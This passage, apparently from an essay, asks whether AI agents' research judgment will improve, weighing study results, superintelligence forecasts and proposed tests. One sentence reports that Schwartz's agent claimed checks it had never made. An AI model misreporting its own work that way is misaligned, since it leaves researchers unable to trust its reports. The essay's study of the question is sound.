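Agents' judgment might improve as their execution did, only later. On this view, agents are weak at choosing directions now for the same reason they were weak at coding in 2023, and a few more releases will fix it. The best evidence comes from the four tasks on which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. Opus 5 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both could see their scores, and about nine times as efficient when neither could. If the newer model had only become better at raising a score it could see, its lead should have shrunk when the scores were hidden. But the comparison covers only two models and four tasks, its margins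 of error are wide, and people still chose the problems.

Forecasts of very fast AI progress depend heavily on this view. Jaffe and Sherburn put the growth rate they measured into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how quickly AI could automate its own development. The chance that better taste alone would make progress speed up without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, including choosing problems, improve as fast as the part they did. Nothing in their study supports that assumption, and they call the results naive extrapolations.

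A less optimistic forecast is that judgment will improve only where somebody can score the outcome. Agents have improved a great deal at scored work, and no comparable improvement is visible in how they choose between untested proposals. Even this forecast may be too optimistic, because reinforcement learning failed to produce better top ideas even with a score. But "only" is probably too strong. Gong and colleagues' advice improved predictions without any record of which decisions had turned out well, though the predictions only became closer to what people did. The range of things that can be scored also grows whenever someone builds a good test. Opus 5 often built a reasonable one for itself when the real score was hidden, and if later models do this well, they could turn parts of an open question into measurable targets.

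There is more evidence that agents will learn the parts of judgment in a different order from students, because to some extent they already have. Fable 5.1 chose experiments about as well as the best experts but lacked their habit of checking for noise, which students normally learn long before they match senior researchers. Schwartz's agent could do a second-year project but reported checks it had never made. If this continues, agents won't reach "PhD level" on any one date. They could design experiments better than most professors while still unable to tell which questions are worth a year of work.

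This forecast is compatible with either of the others, which disagree mainly about whether agents will get better at choosing questions without a score. The evidence suggests that over the next few releases agents will steadily improve at decisions within a project, but it is unclear whether they will improve at choosing projects. Repeating Baig and colleagues' test on each new model, with many more pairs and with proposals that somebody later carried out, would help settle this. Scores should eventually rise if the improvement is only delayed, but stay near chance if models learn only from scored outcomes.

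Schwartz's ladder also suggests a test that is easier to run. Third-year students sometimes discover that the question they started with was wrong. A supervisor could give an agent several projects, a few of which rest on a mistaken question, and count how often it reports the mistake before writing the paper. The agent that kept an outdated definition of postal voting would have failed this test, as would the one that spent 33 sessions on a design that could not work.
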